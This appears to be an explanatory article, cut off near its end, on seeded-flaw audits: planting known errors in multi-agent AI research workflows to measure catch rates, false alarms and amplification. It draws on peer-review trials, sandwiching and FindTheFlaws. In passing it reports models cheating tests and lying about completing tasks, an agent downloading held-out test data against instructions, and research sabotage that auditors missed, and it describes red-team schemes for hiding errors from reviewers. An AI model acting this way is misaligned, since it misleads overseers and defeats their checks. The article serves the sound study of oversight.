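# Planting known flaws in AI research workflows to measure how many errors are caught

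## What is a seeded-flaw audit, and why run one on AI research?

A seeded-flaw audit tests how reliably the people or programs in a research process notice mistakes. An auditor deliberately puts an error into a piece of work, records what and where it is, lets the work go on as usual, and then checks what happened to it. Software engineers began testing programs this way in the 1970s, and medical editors later tried it on their peer reviewers. The newest subjects are AI agents, which are language models that can search, run code and work through a long task step by step.

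Suppose four agents are preparing a report on whether a tutoring method raises exam results. A literature agent gathers summaries of published studies, an analyst agent weighs them, a writer agent drafts the report, and a reviewer agent checks the draft. The auditor alters the summary of a study that found results fell, so that it reports a rise. If the literature agent opens the original study, it may detect the contradiction, which counts as a catch. If it doesn't, the analyst may count the study as support, the writer may include it in a sentence about "consistent" gains, and the reviewer may approve the draft because it matches the analyst's notes. The report then presents the false claim without its source and with more certainty than the altered summary did. Alternatively, the analyst may leave the study out because it is small, in which case the final report is correct even though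 no agent detected the error.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a real experiment close to this one. The experimenters gave a research agent fabricated files containing false claims, and the agent could also consult public sources online. A second language model then judged whether the agent's final report had adopted the claims. A report counted as adopting a claim if it presented the claim as true in its own conclusions, but not if it only quoted the claim or set it against better public evidence.

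A seeded flaw, or planted flaw, is an error that the auditor inserted at a known location. A natural flaw is one that arose in the work by itself. A multi-agent workflow is a task divided among several agents that read and reuse each other's output, like the four above. Amplification occurs when a flaw spreads or is stated more confidently as later agents repeat it, cite it or build on it. The catch rate is the share of seeded flaws that the reviewer, or the group of agents, identifies.

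A catch rate means little on its own. Imagine a reviewer that objects to the statistics in every paper it reads. Plant a statistical error in each of fifty papers and this reviewer will catch all fifty. So the auditor also hands over clean copies, the same papers with nothing planted in them, and measures the false-alarm rate: how often the reviewer flags sound work as flawed. Here that would be 100% too, and the perfect catch rate turns out to be worthless. (A clean copy is clean only of planted flaws. It can still contain natural ones, so some of the "false" alarms may be correct.)

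Auditors plant flaws because natural ones are hard to count. Someone has to find them first, and the most worrying are those that everyone missed. There is plenty of evidence that natural flaws exist. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on misattributed numbers in the work of AI research agents, cites a benchmark called MLR-Bench, whose creators found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases they inspected. But such verdicts come almost entirely from expert review or from a single language model acting as judge, and according to the paper, no known study checks them claim by claim against blinded human labels. An auditor who plants a flaw knows for certain that at least one error is there.

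### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Some kinds of research need a seeded-flaw audit more than others. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026).

A crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies for its field, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

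Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though writing down a rule for this is difficult. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard-to-supervise only if human judgement on it is also systematically flawed. Their research example is judging how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to the question of whether a different, more capable model has a hidden objective. The model in the experiment is a "model organism", meaning that researchers deliberately gave it some fault to study it.

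The word "systematically" matters in that definition because a larger panel of judges averages out random errors, but only becomes more confident if its members all lean the same way. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Physics recovered because its hypotheses are comparatively easy to test. Bowkis and colleagues think repeated testing has worked less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

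Even research tasks that look clear-cut involve judgment calls. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret transcripts and how to present the results. A seeded flaw in research code might therefore be an ordinary bug, which a test could expose, or a poor choice of what to measure, which would run without raising an error.

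Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, similarly sorts research by how people evaluate it. He places "number-go-up" work, which is judged mainly by whether some crisp metric improved, among the easiest to evaluate. Research on making AI more capable includes a lot of this work. He suspects that at least some forms of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, are especially difficult to evaluate, even compared with other sciences.

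### The argument for undetected errors

Agents are also already entering alignment research. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that during 2025 Claude came to write almost all of the research code, run standard workflows mostly by itself, and read most of the transcripts. He acknowledges that fuzzy tasks, such as applying research taste, might become the bottleneck.

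Bowkis and colleagues start from a common plan for handing alignment research over to AI agents. Under this plan, developers would build agents that can do empirical alignment work, confirm that these agents are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective), use them to study the next generation of agents, and hand over more of the research each time. In every round, the programme has to produce an overall safety assessment, a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming.

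Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the case where every agent is working in good faith and the safety assessment looks convincing, but it is wrong in a way that nobody has noticed. They set aside two other familiar failures, in which a scheming agent sabotages the research or the researchers fail to find a solution and know that they have failed.

Researchers cannot safely test a possibly dangerous system by deploying it where it could do serious harm. They must therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on model organisms and probes of a model's internal activity, and then judge what the results imply about the real system. That judgement is hard to supervise. An agent that learns it from human feedback will also learn the humans' mistakes, and humans who later review the agent's work will apply the same faulty judgement again.

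In most fields, later experience would expose the error. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin contrasts capabilities research with alignment research. An idea for improving capabilities is hard to judge in isolation, but benchmark scores eventually show whether it works. Alignment may have no equally safe feedback, because the decisive experiment would be to release a misaligned superintelligence and see what happens.

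Errors can get into a safety assessment in two ways. In an output-level failure, an individual piece of research is wrong. In an aggregation-level failure, each piece is sound within its stated uncertainty, but whoever combines the pieces misjudges how far those uncertainties depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming and that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. To use invented numbers, if the odds that the next agent is scheming start out even and each paper halves them, ten independent papers bring them down to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But suppose there is still a 10% chance, after all ten results, that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers are worthless and the probability returns to 50%. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. Even if none of the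 ten papers contains a mistake, treating them as independent would therefore understate the probability of scheming by a factor of about fifty.

An auditor could plant an output-level failure by altering a result in one paper, or an aggregation-level failure by leaving the papers unchanged and adding a synthesis that treats two studies of the same data as independent.

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think that AI errors will be harder to find. The most important is probably optimisation pressure. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that survive training will tend to be those that judges overlook. Second, agents may make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, and reviewers don't usually look for these. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so tip off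 the model under test. Third, agents with the same weights, training process and data are likely to make the same mistakes. Fourth, the volume of AI research will multiply the hidden links between findings and push reviewers to read faster. Finally, the solutions for very capable systems may rest on arguments that humans cannot follow at all, which would leave human reviewers unable to check them.

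Bowkis and colleagues rely mostly on argument and present no experiment of their own. The figures they cite support one step of that argument, that current models produce faulty or misleading work, particularly on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing the task in 29% of samples, according to the developers' own reports. But these figures concern crisp tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues grant that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present. Cheating on a coding test also differs from misjudging, in good faith, what an experiment shows.

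The steps about fuzzy research have less support. The history of science shows that human judgement has sometimes gone wrong for decades, and older research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, lends some weight to the worry about hurried reviewers. But the paper doesn't compare how often reviewers miss AI errors and human errors in the same kind of work. The claim that AI errors will be harder to spot is therefore a prediction, though one with plausible mechanisms behind it. The paper claims only that reviewed AI research on alignment *could* contain more errors than the human equivalent.

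One could reasonably reply that people still read the important results and can instruct agents to avoid mistakes they see them repeat, and that most of the small judgement calls in a project probably don't affect its conclusion. Successful experiments with automated alignment research do not settle the disagreement, because they tend to use tasks with a score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for instance, had agents work on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and it cautions that its results may not carry over to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research.

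An experimenter can at least partly observe what happens to a bad judgement call inside a workflow by planting one and checking whether it affects the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version of this among their ideas for future work. A red team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team would try to catch them with the help of other agents. The teams would then catalogue which errors got through, how severe they were, and which review procedures worked best.

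### Planted bugs and doctored manuscripts

The idea is much older than AI agents. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM described adding known faults to a program and recording how many of them the testers found. If testers find real faults about as readily as planted ones, the results can also be used to estimate how many real faults remain. Programmers also hunted for errors more enthusiastically when they knew that somebody else had planted some in the code. Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky's survey for the US National Bureau of Standards, *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, lists error seeding among the established techniques. It also lists mutation analysis, in which engineers make many slightly altered versions of a program and count how many of them the tests can tell from the original.

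Medical editors have used the method to test human reviewers. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, introduced eight areas of weakness, and sent it to 420 reviewers from the journal's database. To test whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports, they divided the reviewers at random into five groups. Four groups covered the combinations of named or hidden authors and signed or unsigned reports. The fifth received the paper in the journal's usual way and was kept unaware of the study, because reviewers might read more carefully if they knew they were being tested.

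Of the 420 reviewers, 221 sent reports. On average they commented on two of the eight weaknesses, a catch rate of 25%. Sixteen percent found none, and *The Peer Review Process*, a later review of the field, points out that nobody found more than five. The group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1, with no statistically significant differences, so neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring signatures helped reviewers find errors.

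Ten years later, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported a larger trial that tested whether training would help. The researchers randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them all the same three papers over the study period. They had inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each paper. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review.

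| Paper | Major errors planted | Average number found | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (before training) | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

Training made only a slight difference. Reviewers who recommended rejection found more flaws. Over 60% of them identified biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection.

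These figures give only a rough human baseline for AI reviewers, because a catch rate depends on how obvious the planted errors are and neither trial included the false-alarm rate among its main outcome measures. Even so, an AI reviewer that misses half the flaws in an audit is not necessarily worse than the people it might replace.

Journals normally use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each caught 30% of errors independently, together they would catch about 66%. But the reviewers in the second trial tended to miss the same types of error. They found biased randomisation most often in all three papers, while errors about the study's context were among those they were particularly likely to miss. A third reviewer who shares the others' blind spots adds little. Agents that share weights and training data may have this problem more severely.

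Both trials stopped when the reviewer's report came back, whereas in a multi-agent workflow other agents may already have built on the flaw by the time a reviewer sees it. The medical researchers could also choose their errors more easily. Methodologists agree that biased randomisation weakens a trial, so there was no dispute about whether a reviewer who pointed it out was right. There is no comparable agreement about what a mixed set of safety tests implies, so an auditor who wants to plant a bad judgement of that kind first needs a way to be sure it is bad. One option is sandwiching, which means choosing questions that experts can judge and the reviewers under test cannot.

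## How can a flaw be planted where there is no answer key?

If an auditor changes a sample size in a paper from 48 to 84, anyone with the data can confirm that the new figure is wrong, so a reviewer who accepts it has missed a flaw. But if the auditor adds a claim that we can learn a good deal about the next commercial model from an experiment on a small model organism, competent researchers would disagree about it. When a reviewer accepts that claim, it is unclear whether they missed a flaw or made a reasonable judgement.

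A planted error is a flaw only if competent people agree that it is. Without that agreement, neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate means much. The catch rate falls when a reviewer accepts a planted claim that is defensible, and the false-alarm rate rises when a reviewer objects to a doubtful claim that was already in the clean copy. Benchmarks that insert errors into papers automatically can avoid much of this problem by sticking to mathematics, numbers and citations, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does for three of its four error types. There are fewer errors of these kinds to plant in fuzzy research.

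Experts can agree and still be wrong, as physicists were about the aether, so an auditor needs some reason to trust them on the particular question.

Several methods can still produce an answer key. Each replaces the question nobody can settle with a related, answerable one, and each replacement relies on an assumption.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed the method that researchers now call sandwiching. GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, had been trained on a great deal of medical text and could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on the internet, but it tended to imitate them instead. Cotra wanted researchers to practise on "fuzzy" tasks, meaning tasks with no adequate automatic training signal, such as giving health advice.

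Her plan was to pick a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people, the non-experts, and less capable than another, the experts. The non-experts try to get judgements out of the model that match the experts' own. The experts take no part until the end, when they assess the result. This puts the non-experts roughly where everyone may be one day, working with a system that knows more than they do and that they can't fully trust, except that in the experiment the experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

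Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model, then answered different questions alone. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The other came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Most educated readers could answer the QuALITY questions if they had time to read the story, so the researchers gave participants only five minutes to make them stand in for non-experts.

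| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of the people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone, but not as well as experts. They also became much more confident and sometimes accepted plausible-sounding false claims. Even when the group's combined MMLU answer had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong about one time in five.

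The experiment was small, with results from four people per task. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each group for scoring so well alone (84% and 89%) that they hardly counted as a non-expert. Existing answer labels replaced the experts, and participants saw the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible when supervising work on an unsolved problem. The tasks also weren't fuzzy, because the questions were multiple choice. Where the stories called for interpretation, participants reported that the model was less useful and more likely to make things up. Bowman and colleagues therefore showed that researchers can set up a sandwiching experiment, but not how well the method works for judgements about research.

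An auditor using sandwiching in a seeded-flaw audit would have one group of specialists write a bad judgement into a piece of work, and a second group, not told which passage had changed, confirm that it was bad. The auditor would then give the work to people from another field, or to agents, and score them against the specialists' verdict. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks of this kind, which are easy for a domain expert to supervise and hard for anyone else, as stand-ins for research that is hard for everyone to supervise.

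A stand-in task is useful only to the extent that it resembles the task it replaces. One commenter on Cotra's post pointed out that people hardly disagree about the standards for judging medical advice, and doubted that practice on such tasks would capture deeper disputes about what an AI system ought to do. The same doubt could apply to safety evidence, since researchers disagree partly about the standards for judging it. Cotra hoped that techniques that work for people at several levels of ability would keep working once models surpassed the best experts. That may be right, but sandwiching can't test it, because no one could then supply the answer key.

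### Research whose outcome is now known

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a second stand-in, which is research that people completed after a model's training data ended. The judgement calls were fuzzy when the researchers made them, but we now know how they turned out. Bowkis and colleagues propose collecting a finished project's notes, intermediate documents and code, and testing how well agents can continue the work from there. An auditor could adapt this by finding a point where the team was choosing between two readings of a result, and rewriting the notes to treat the wrong reading as settled.

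This assumes that the agents don't know the outcome, which is hard to ensure. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) had to exclude a rival research agent, Kosmos, from one comparison in *DiscoveryAgent* because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet. Their own system also downloaded held-out test data in an early run, despite instructions not to. An auditor would therefore have to block or at least log web access. Using older models would make more completed research available, but it would mean testing reviewers that few people still use.

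Hindsight is the other difficulty, because a judgement can be reasonable given the evidence at the time and still turn out to be wrong. If an auditor plants an interpretation that the evidence favoured in March but an experiment refuted in June, a good reviewer of the March notes should accept it. To count it as a flaw, the auditor has to show that the March evidence already weighed against it, and experts may well disagree about that.

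Completed research is also scarcest on the questions where it is most needed. Researchers on many projects have since found out whether a training method raised a score, but the decisive test for scheming is too dangerous to run. Bowkis and colleagues propose the idea but do not test it.

### Experts who mark the errors in advance

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long answers in which experts checked the reasoning as well as the final answer.

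Three of the datasets contain planted errors. Modified TheoremQA has 95 mathematics and science problems, each with an expert's solution and a copy in which GPT-4 corrupted a step. GPQA Diamond Plus has 191 very difficult science questions, each with a sound solution and a flawed one. Experts, most with doctorates, revised most of the flawed solutions, aiming to make them convincing to a non-expert who could search the internet. Python650 has 648 programming problems, about half with a correct program and half with a program into which GPT-4 introduced a bug.

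The other two contain errors that models made by themselves. Adversarial MedQA has 319 medical exam questions with explanations from a GPT-4 model, and the researchers chose the questions so that 80% of the model's answers were wrong. CELS has 452 model-written arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Half the arguments support the wrong answer, and at least two experts judged every sentence.

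GPQA Diamond Plus is probably the most useful of these for an auditor, because its paired solutions work like a seeded copy and a clean copy of the same work. The researchers asked five models whether each solution was correct and, if not, where the first error was. A judge model compared the models' answers with the experts' notes.

| Model | Rejected the flawed solution | Identified the actual error | Rejected the sound solution |
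|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 46% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks excellent in the first column of figures, but it also rejected most of the sound solutions. Every model rejected flawed solutions far more often than it could identify their flaws. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current reviewers, but they show why an auditor should ask a reviewer to identify the error as well as give a verdict.

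The experts in CELS did not always agree, even though the questions had official answers. They agreed on 80% of sentences about surgery and law and 84% of those about Lojban. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappas ranged from about 0.5 for law to 0.66 for Lojban, which is moderate to fairly good.

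Recchia and colleagues labelled disputed sentences as ambiguous and left them out of the scores, which removed 890 of 4,843 sentences (18%). They also set aside 97 of the 319 medical questions because neither clinician had arrived at the official answer. In some of those cases, both clinicians or the official answer may have been wrong. In others, doctors trained in Britain may have followed different practice from that tested in the American exam.

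This filtering makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it removes the most ambiguous items. A catch rate on the remaining items measures performance where experts agree, and reviewers could do much worse on the rest. An auditor who uses this method should at least report how many proposed seeds the experts rejected. It would be better to keep the disputed seeds and report results separately for each level of expert agreement.

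The medical results raise a further problem for sandwiching. A single clinician identified the annotated error in 34% of flawed answers, compared with 66% for o3-mini. The answer key drew on several clinicians and took them a median of 29 minutes per question, so it was presumably better than any one of them alone. But if a small model from early 2025 could beat individual doctors at finding these errors, auditors will need increasingly strong panels to outperform the agents they test.

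The hardest test in the collection used explanations that reached the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning. o3-mini, the best of the models, identified the fault in only 24% of them, and human experts did so in 26%. Recchia and colleagues suspect that some of these cases are inherently ambiguous. Because the verdict was right, reviewers also couldn't infer from it that there was an error somewhere, as they could have from a wrong one.

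### Flaws inside an argument

Experts who disagree about a conclusion may still agree about a step in the argument for it. Two researchers could disagree about whether a model is honest and both accept that "it passed these tests, so it would pass any test" is a bad inference. An auditor can therefore plant an inference that doesn't follow from its premises without having to settle whether the conclusion is true.

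This works best when the argument is deductive, so that each step either follows or doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues note that debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, relies on breaking a claim down in this way, and the judge may then need to examine only one crucial step. But the parts of a safety assessment are usually probability estimates, so the premises make the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. The objection then becomes that the conclusion follows less strongly than the author thinks, which leaves more room for disagreement. Charitable readers also supply unstated premises.

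Reviewers can easily miss even an indisputable flaw of this kind. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research by groups of agents, cites a trial in which 68% of 203 human reviewers did not notice that a paper's results didn't support its conclusions.

Here is a short argument that a model is honest because ten evaluations agree. It is an invented example, and this version is the clean copy:

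In ten evaluations, the model almost never gave an answer that it had reason to believe was false. All ten used short questions. They also all inferred what the model believed from its answer to a neutrally worded version of the question, so if that method fails, all ten results are unreliable. An earlier study found that models with good scores on such tests often misled users during long tasks. The evaluations therefore give some reason to think that the model answers short questions honestly.

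The auditor first reverses the cited finding by changing "often misled" to "rarely misled". As long as the study states its finding clearly, practically every competent reader who checks the study will agree that the altered sentence is wrong, including those who are convinced that the model is honest. The answer key is about as reliable as it would be for an altered sample size.

Next, the auditor restores the citation and overgeneralises the result, so that the last sentence reads, "The evaluations therefore show that the model is honest with its users." Most reviewers would object, since the tests covered only short questions and the argument includes evidence that good scores on those don't carry over to long tasks. But all research generalises beyond its sample, and people disagree about how far it should. Someone who thinks honesty is a fairly stable trait of a model could defend much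 of this generalisation.

The auditor can get more experts to agree that the seed is a flaw by making the leap bigger, but a bigger leap is also easier to spot. If the new conclusion had been only that the model answers medium-length questions honestly, the seed would have been harder to spot, but more experts would have denied that it was a flaw. I suspect this trade-off affects most seeds that consist of a judgement rather than a fact.

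Finally, the auditor restores the original conclusion and replaces the sentence about the shared method with the claim that ten independent tests are very unlikely to be wrong together. This flaw may be harder to find because part of it is a missing sentence. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions.

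Experts would readily agree that the ten tests are not independent. Suppose an honest model passes every test and a dishonest one has a 20% chance of passing each. If the tests were independent, the dishonest model would pass all ten about once in ten million times. But if it also passes all ten whenever the neutral-question method fails, its chance of passing all ten is almost exactly the chance that the method fails.

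Two researchers can read the same ten evaluations, both starting out thinking that the model is as likely to be dishonest as honest, and still reach different conclusions. One puts the chance that the method fails at 0.1% and ends up with a 0.1% probability of dishonesty, so she considers treating the tests as independent a harmless shortcut. The other puts the chance of failure at 30%, ends up at 23%, and considers the same shortcut a serious mistake. They disagree about how far to trust the method, and an eleventh test of the same kind wouldn't settle that.

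The auditor can also be less sure here than in the citation example that the clean copy is free of flaws. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do, and that researchers will not know about some of these links. A reviewer who reports a hidden dependence in the clean copy may be right, and the auditor may have no way to tell.

One remedy is to build the dependence into the test. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents' predictions on sets of correlated events, where the outcomes show whether an agent combined the evidence correctly. This gives the auditor a reliable answer key, but an agent that can handle a dependence in a prediction exercise might still miss one buried in the methods sections of ten papers.

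### Hiding errors from a blue team

Bowkis and colleagues propose a red-team exercise that would come closer to real research. An agent would hide errors across a collection of papers, so it could plant some that can't be detected from any single paper, such as a shared assumption that each paper mentions only in passing. The blue team would have to consider the papers together to find it.

The red team's record of what it hid would serve as the answer key. The record would identify each change, but it wouldn't establish that the change was a flaw. The blue team could fairly argue that a planted interpretation was reasonable, so the exercise would need referees to decide, preferably before anyone knew which changes the blue team had missed. The referees might also disagree about how severe an error is, as the two researchers above would about the independence error.

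A search of preprints found no 2026 experiment that carried out the full proposal. The closest was *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), in which a human expert, rather than an agent, sabotaged individual safety experiments. Human auditors mostly failed to tell the sabotaged experiments from the honest ones.

Queen and colleagues tested something like the blue team's half. They generated a paper from their research agent's work, inserted errors that misrepresented the code or the logs, and gave eight people an hour each to review it. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the full research record and an "audit agent" that could search it and answer questions. The reviewers with the audit agent found an average of 3.50 inserted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the others.

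The difference is large, but it comes from eight people, one paper and a system that the experimenters had built themselves. The better-equipped group also had records that the other group lacked, so the agent may not explain the whole difference. The most important limitation for fuzzy research is that every inserted error contradicted something in the code or the logs, so a patient reviewer could settle each one by looking it up, as with the reversed citation.

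Red teams will be tempted to plant only errors like these because nobody can dispute them. These may also be the errors that agents are best at finding. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a test in which agents reviewed 72 student research projects. The agents reliably caught problems with techniques, code and data, but missed problems of interpretation and context.

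## How do you tell whether a group of agents caught a flaw, ignored it or amplified it?

Scoring a single reviewer is fairly simple, because the review either identifies the planted flaw or doesn't. A group of agents can respond to a flaw in more ways. In the tutoring example, the auditor changed the summary of one study so that a fall in exam results became a rise, and at least six things could then happen to that summary.

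| Fate of the seed | What it looks like in the tutoring workflow |
|---|---|
| Flagged and removed | The literature agent opens the original study, reports the contradiction, and the team corrects the summary. |
| Silently corrected | The literature agent copies the right figure from the original study and tells nobody. |
| Flagged but left in | The reviewer notes that the figure looks odd, but the report goes out unchanged. |
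| Passed on unchanged | The analyst copies the false rise into its notes. |
| Restated with more confidence | "One study found a rise" becomes "research consistently finds gains". |
| Built upon | The analyst uses the false rise to calculate an average effect. |

The last two are both forms of amplification. A seed can also disappear by luck, as when the analyst leaves the study out because it is small. Agents in the same run can also handle one seed differently. For example, the writer may have already built on the false rise before the reviewer flags it. So the auditor has to record what each agent did with the seed, as well as whether the final report still contains it.

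Checking only the final answer would usually not show whether the agents caught, ignored or amplified the flaw. Suppose there are ten studies of equal size. Nine found a rise averaging 4 points and the tenth found a fall of 6, so the true average is a rise of 3 points. If the planted flaw turns the tenth study's fall into a rise of 6, the average becomes 4.2. Either way, the report correctly concludes that the method raises exam results. In one run, the literature agent may have silently corrected the summary. In another, the analyst may have included the false figure in the average and the writer may have ignored the reviewer's objection to it. In a third, the writer may have claimed that all ten studies found gains. A grader who checks only the conclusion will mark all three runs as correct, and any false claim left in the notes will mislead somebody who later uses them to check whether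 the method ever harms pupils.

Correct answers can mask natural errors in the same way. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, had a language model search 1,828 records of multi-agent runs for local errors that did not decide the outcome alone. The model found at least one in 140 of the 258 successful runs (54%). Of the 225 errors in those runs, the agents carried 51 forward without repairing them. In one successful run, an assistant reached an impossible equation through faulty algebra, then wrote a program to search for the answer and never went back to the faulty step. These counts are approximate, because two people who checked a sample of the runs mostly agreed with the model's labels but found errors it had missed. The tasks, such as mathematics problems and web searches, had checkable answers. With a fuzzy task, the auditor may not even be able to tell whether the final answer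 is correct.

### Running the task with and without the seed

To find out what a planted flaw changed, the auditor runs the same task once with the flaw and once on the clean copy, then compares the runs. Both runs use the same model, prompts, tools and order of work.

The clean run should also go through the same software as the seeded one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied faults in messages between agents, such as lost messages and missing content, in more than 29,000 runs. Their program also intercepted messages in the clean runs but passed them on unchanged. Otherwise, the interception itself might have caused a difference between the runs.

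Next, the auditor confirms that the planted flaw reached its target. If the literature agent never opens the altered summary, the agents had no chance to catch the flaw. Zhou and colleagues scheduled a fault in 16,200 runs of their main experiment but excluded 318 from the analysis because the fault never reached its target.

The auditor then compares the messages at each hand-over. If the false rise is in the analyst's input but not in its output, the analyst removed it, deliberately or not. If it is missing from the input too, an earlier agent removed it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares inputs and outputs this way to fit REPA, a model of how errors spread. Zhou and colleagues also followed each fault through the later messages, and found 1,457 runs that succeeded even though the fault had changed what happened later.

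The auditor has to compare the claims made in the two runs' messages, not their wording. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs drift apart even when no flaw is planted, and by the third hand-over their messages may have hardly a sentence in common. Comparing claims is fairly easy when the planted flaw is a reversed finding, which will rarely turn up in a clean run by chance. It is much harder when the flaw is a missing caveat, because agents also leave out caveats in clean runs.

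The same randomness means one pair of runs isn't enough. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports running several coding agents ten times each with identical settings. The scores varied so much that a 3-point improvement in a single run could be chance. They varied even at temperature 0, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites variation of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between single runs on a well-known coding benchmark.

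Those scores are averages over many tasks, and the catch rate for a single seed is even less certain. If a group catches a seed in 7 of 10 runs, its true catch rate for that seed could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. With 70 catches in 100 runs, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that comparing a corrected run only with the original run can be misleading. They took runs containing a local error, restored the system to its state just before the error, and let the agents continue, either with the faulty step corrected or with it left in place. For one group of agents solving mathematics problems, 49% of the failed runs succeeded with the correction and 42% succeeded without it, a difference small enough to be chance. For a different group answering exam questions, the figures were 47% and 1%, so the correction clearly made a difference there.

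Before deciding that a planted flaw changed the outcome, the auditor should compare several runs without planted flaws to see how much their outcomes differ anyway.

### Clean copies and the number of seeds

Clean runs also give the false-alarm rate, which exposes a reviewer that flags everything. Because the auditor knows where the seed is, they can compare how often the reviewer objects to that passage with and without the seed, which is more precise than comparing overall rates. Suppose the reviewer objects to the altered summary in 15 of 20 seeded runs and to the unaltered summary in 12 of 20 clean runs. Its apparent catch rate is 75%, but the seed raised the frequency of objections by only 15 percentage points. The auditor should also read the objections, since a complaint about the study's sample size doesn't count as catching a reversed result.

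False alarms can also do harm in a group of agents. An agent that receives twenty objections, only one of them valid, may ignore the valid one or "correct" the nineteen claims that were sound.

Each run should contain few seeds, preferably one. The *BMJ* trials put eight weaknesses or fourteen errors into each paper, which was reasonable because the researchers only wanted to count what each reviewer found. But in a workflow, seeds can affect one another. An agent that finds one planted error may start checking more carefully, which would raise the catch rate for the others. One seed may also hide another. If the auditor reverses a study's result and also shrinks its sample, the analyst may discard the study for being too small, and nobody will learn whether the reversal would have been caught. The auditor may also be unable to tell which seed made the final report wrong.

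*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes an experiment that planted one error per run. After an agent wrote its first request to a tool, the experimenters changed a single detail, for example from London to Manchester, before the tool received the request. The agent could therefore notice the error only from the tool's reply. The logs kept both versions of the request, so there was no doubt about what the agent had asked for.

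Planting only one seed per run requires many runs. Testing fifty seeds ten times each takes 500 seeded runs, although seeds planted in the same task can share a set of clean runs. The seed still isn't completely isolated, because the agents will add flaws of their own.

### When a judge model counts a warning as an error

Reading the messages from 500 runs is tedious, so auditors usually ask a judge model to decide what happened to each planted flaw. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes how badly this can go wrong, using an example from Rodrigues's own earlier work.

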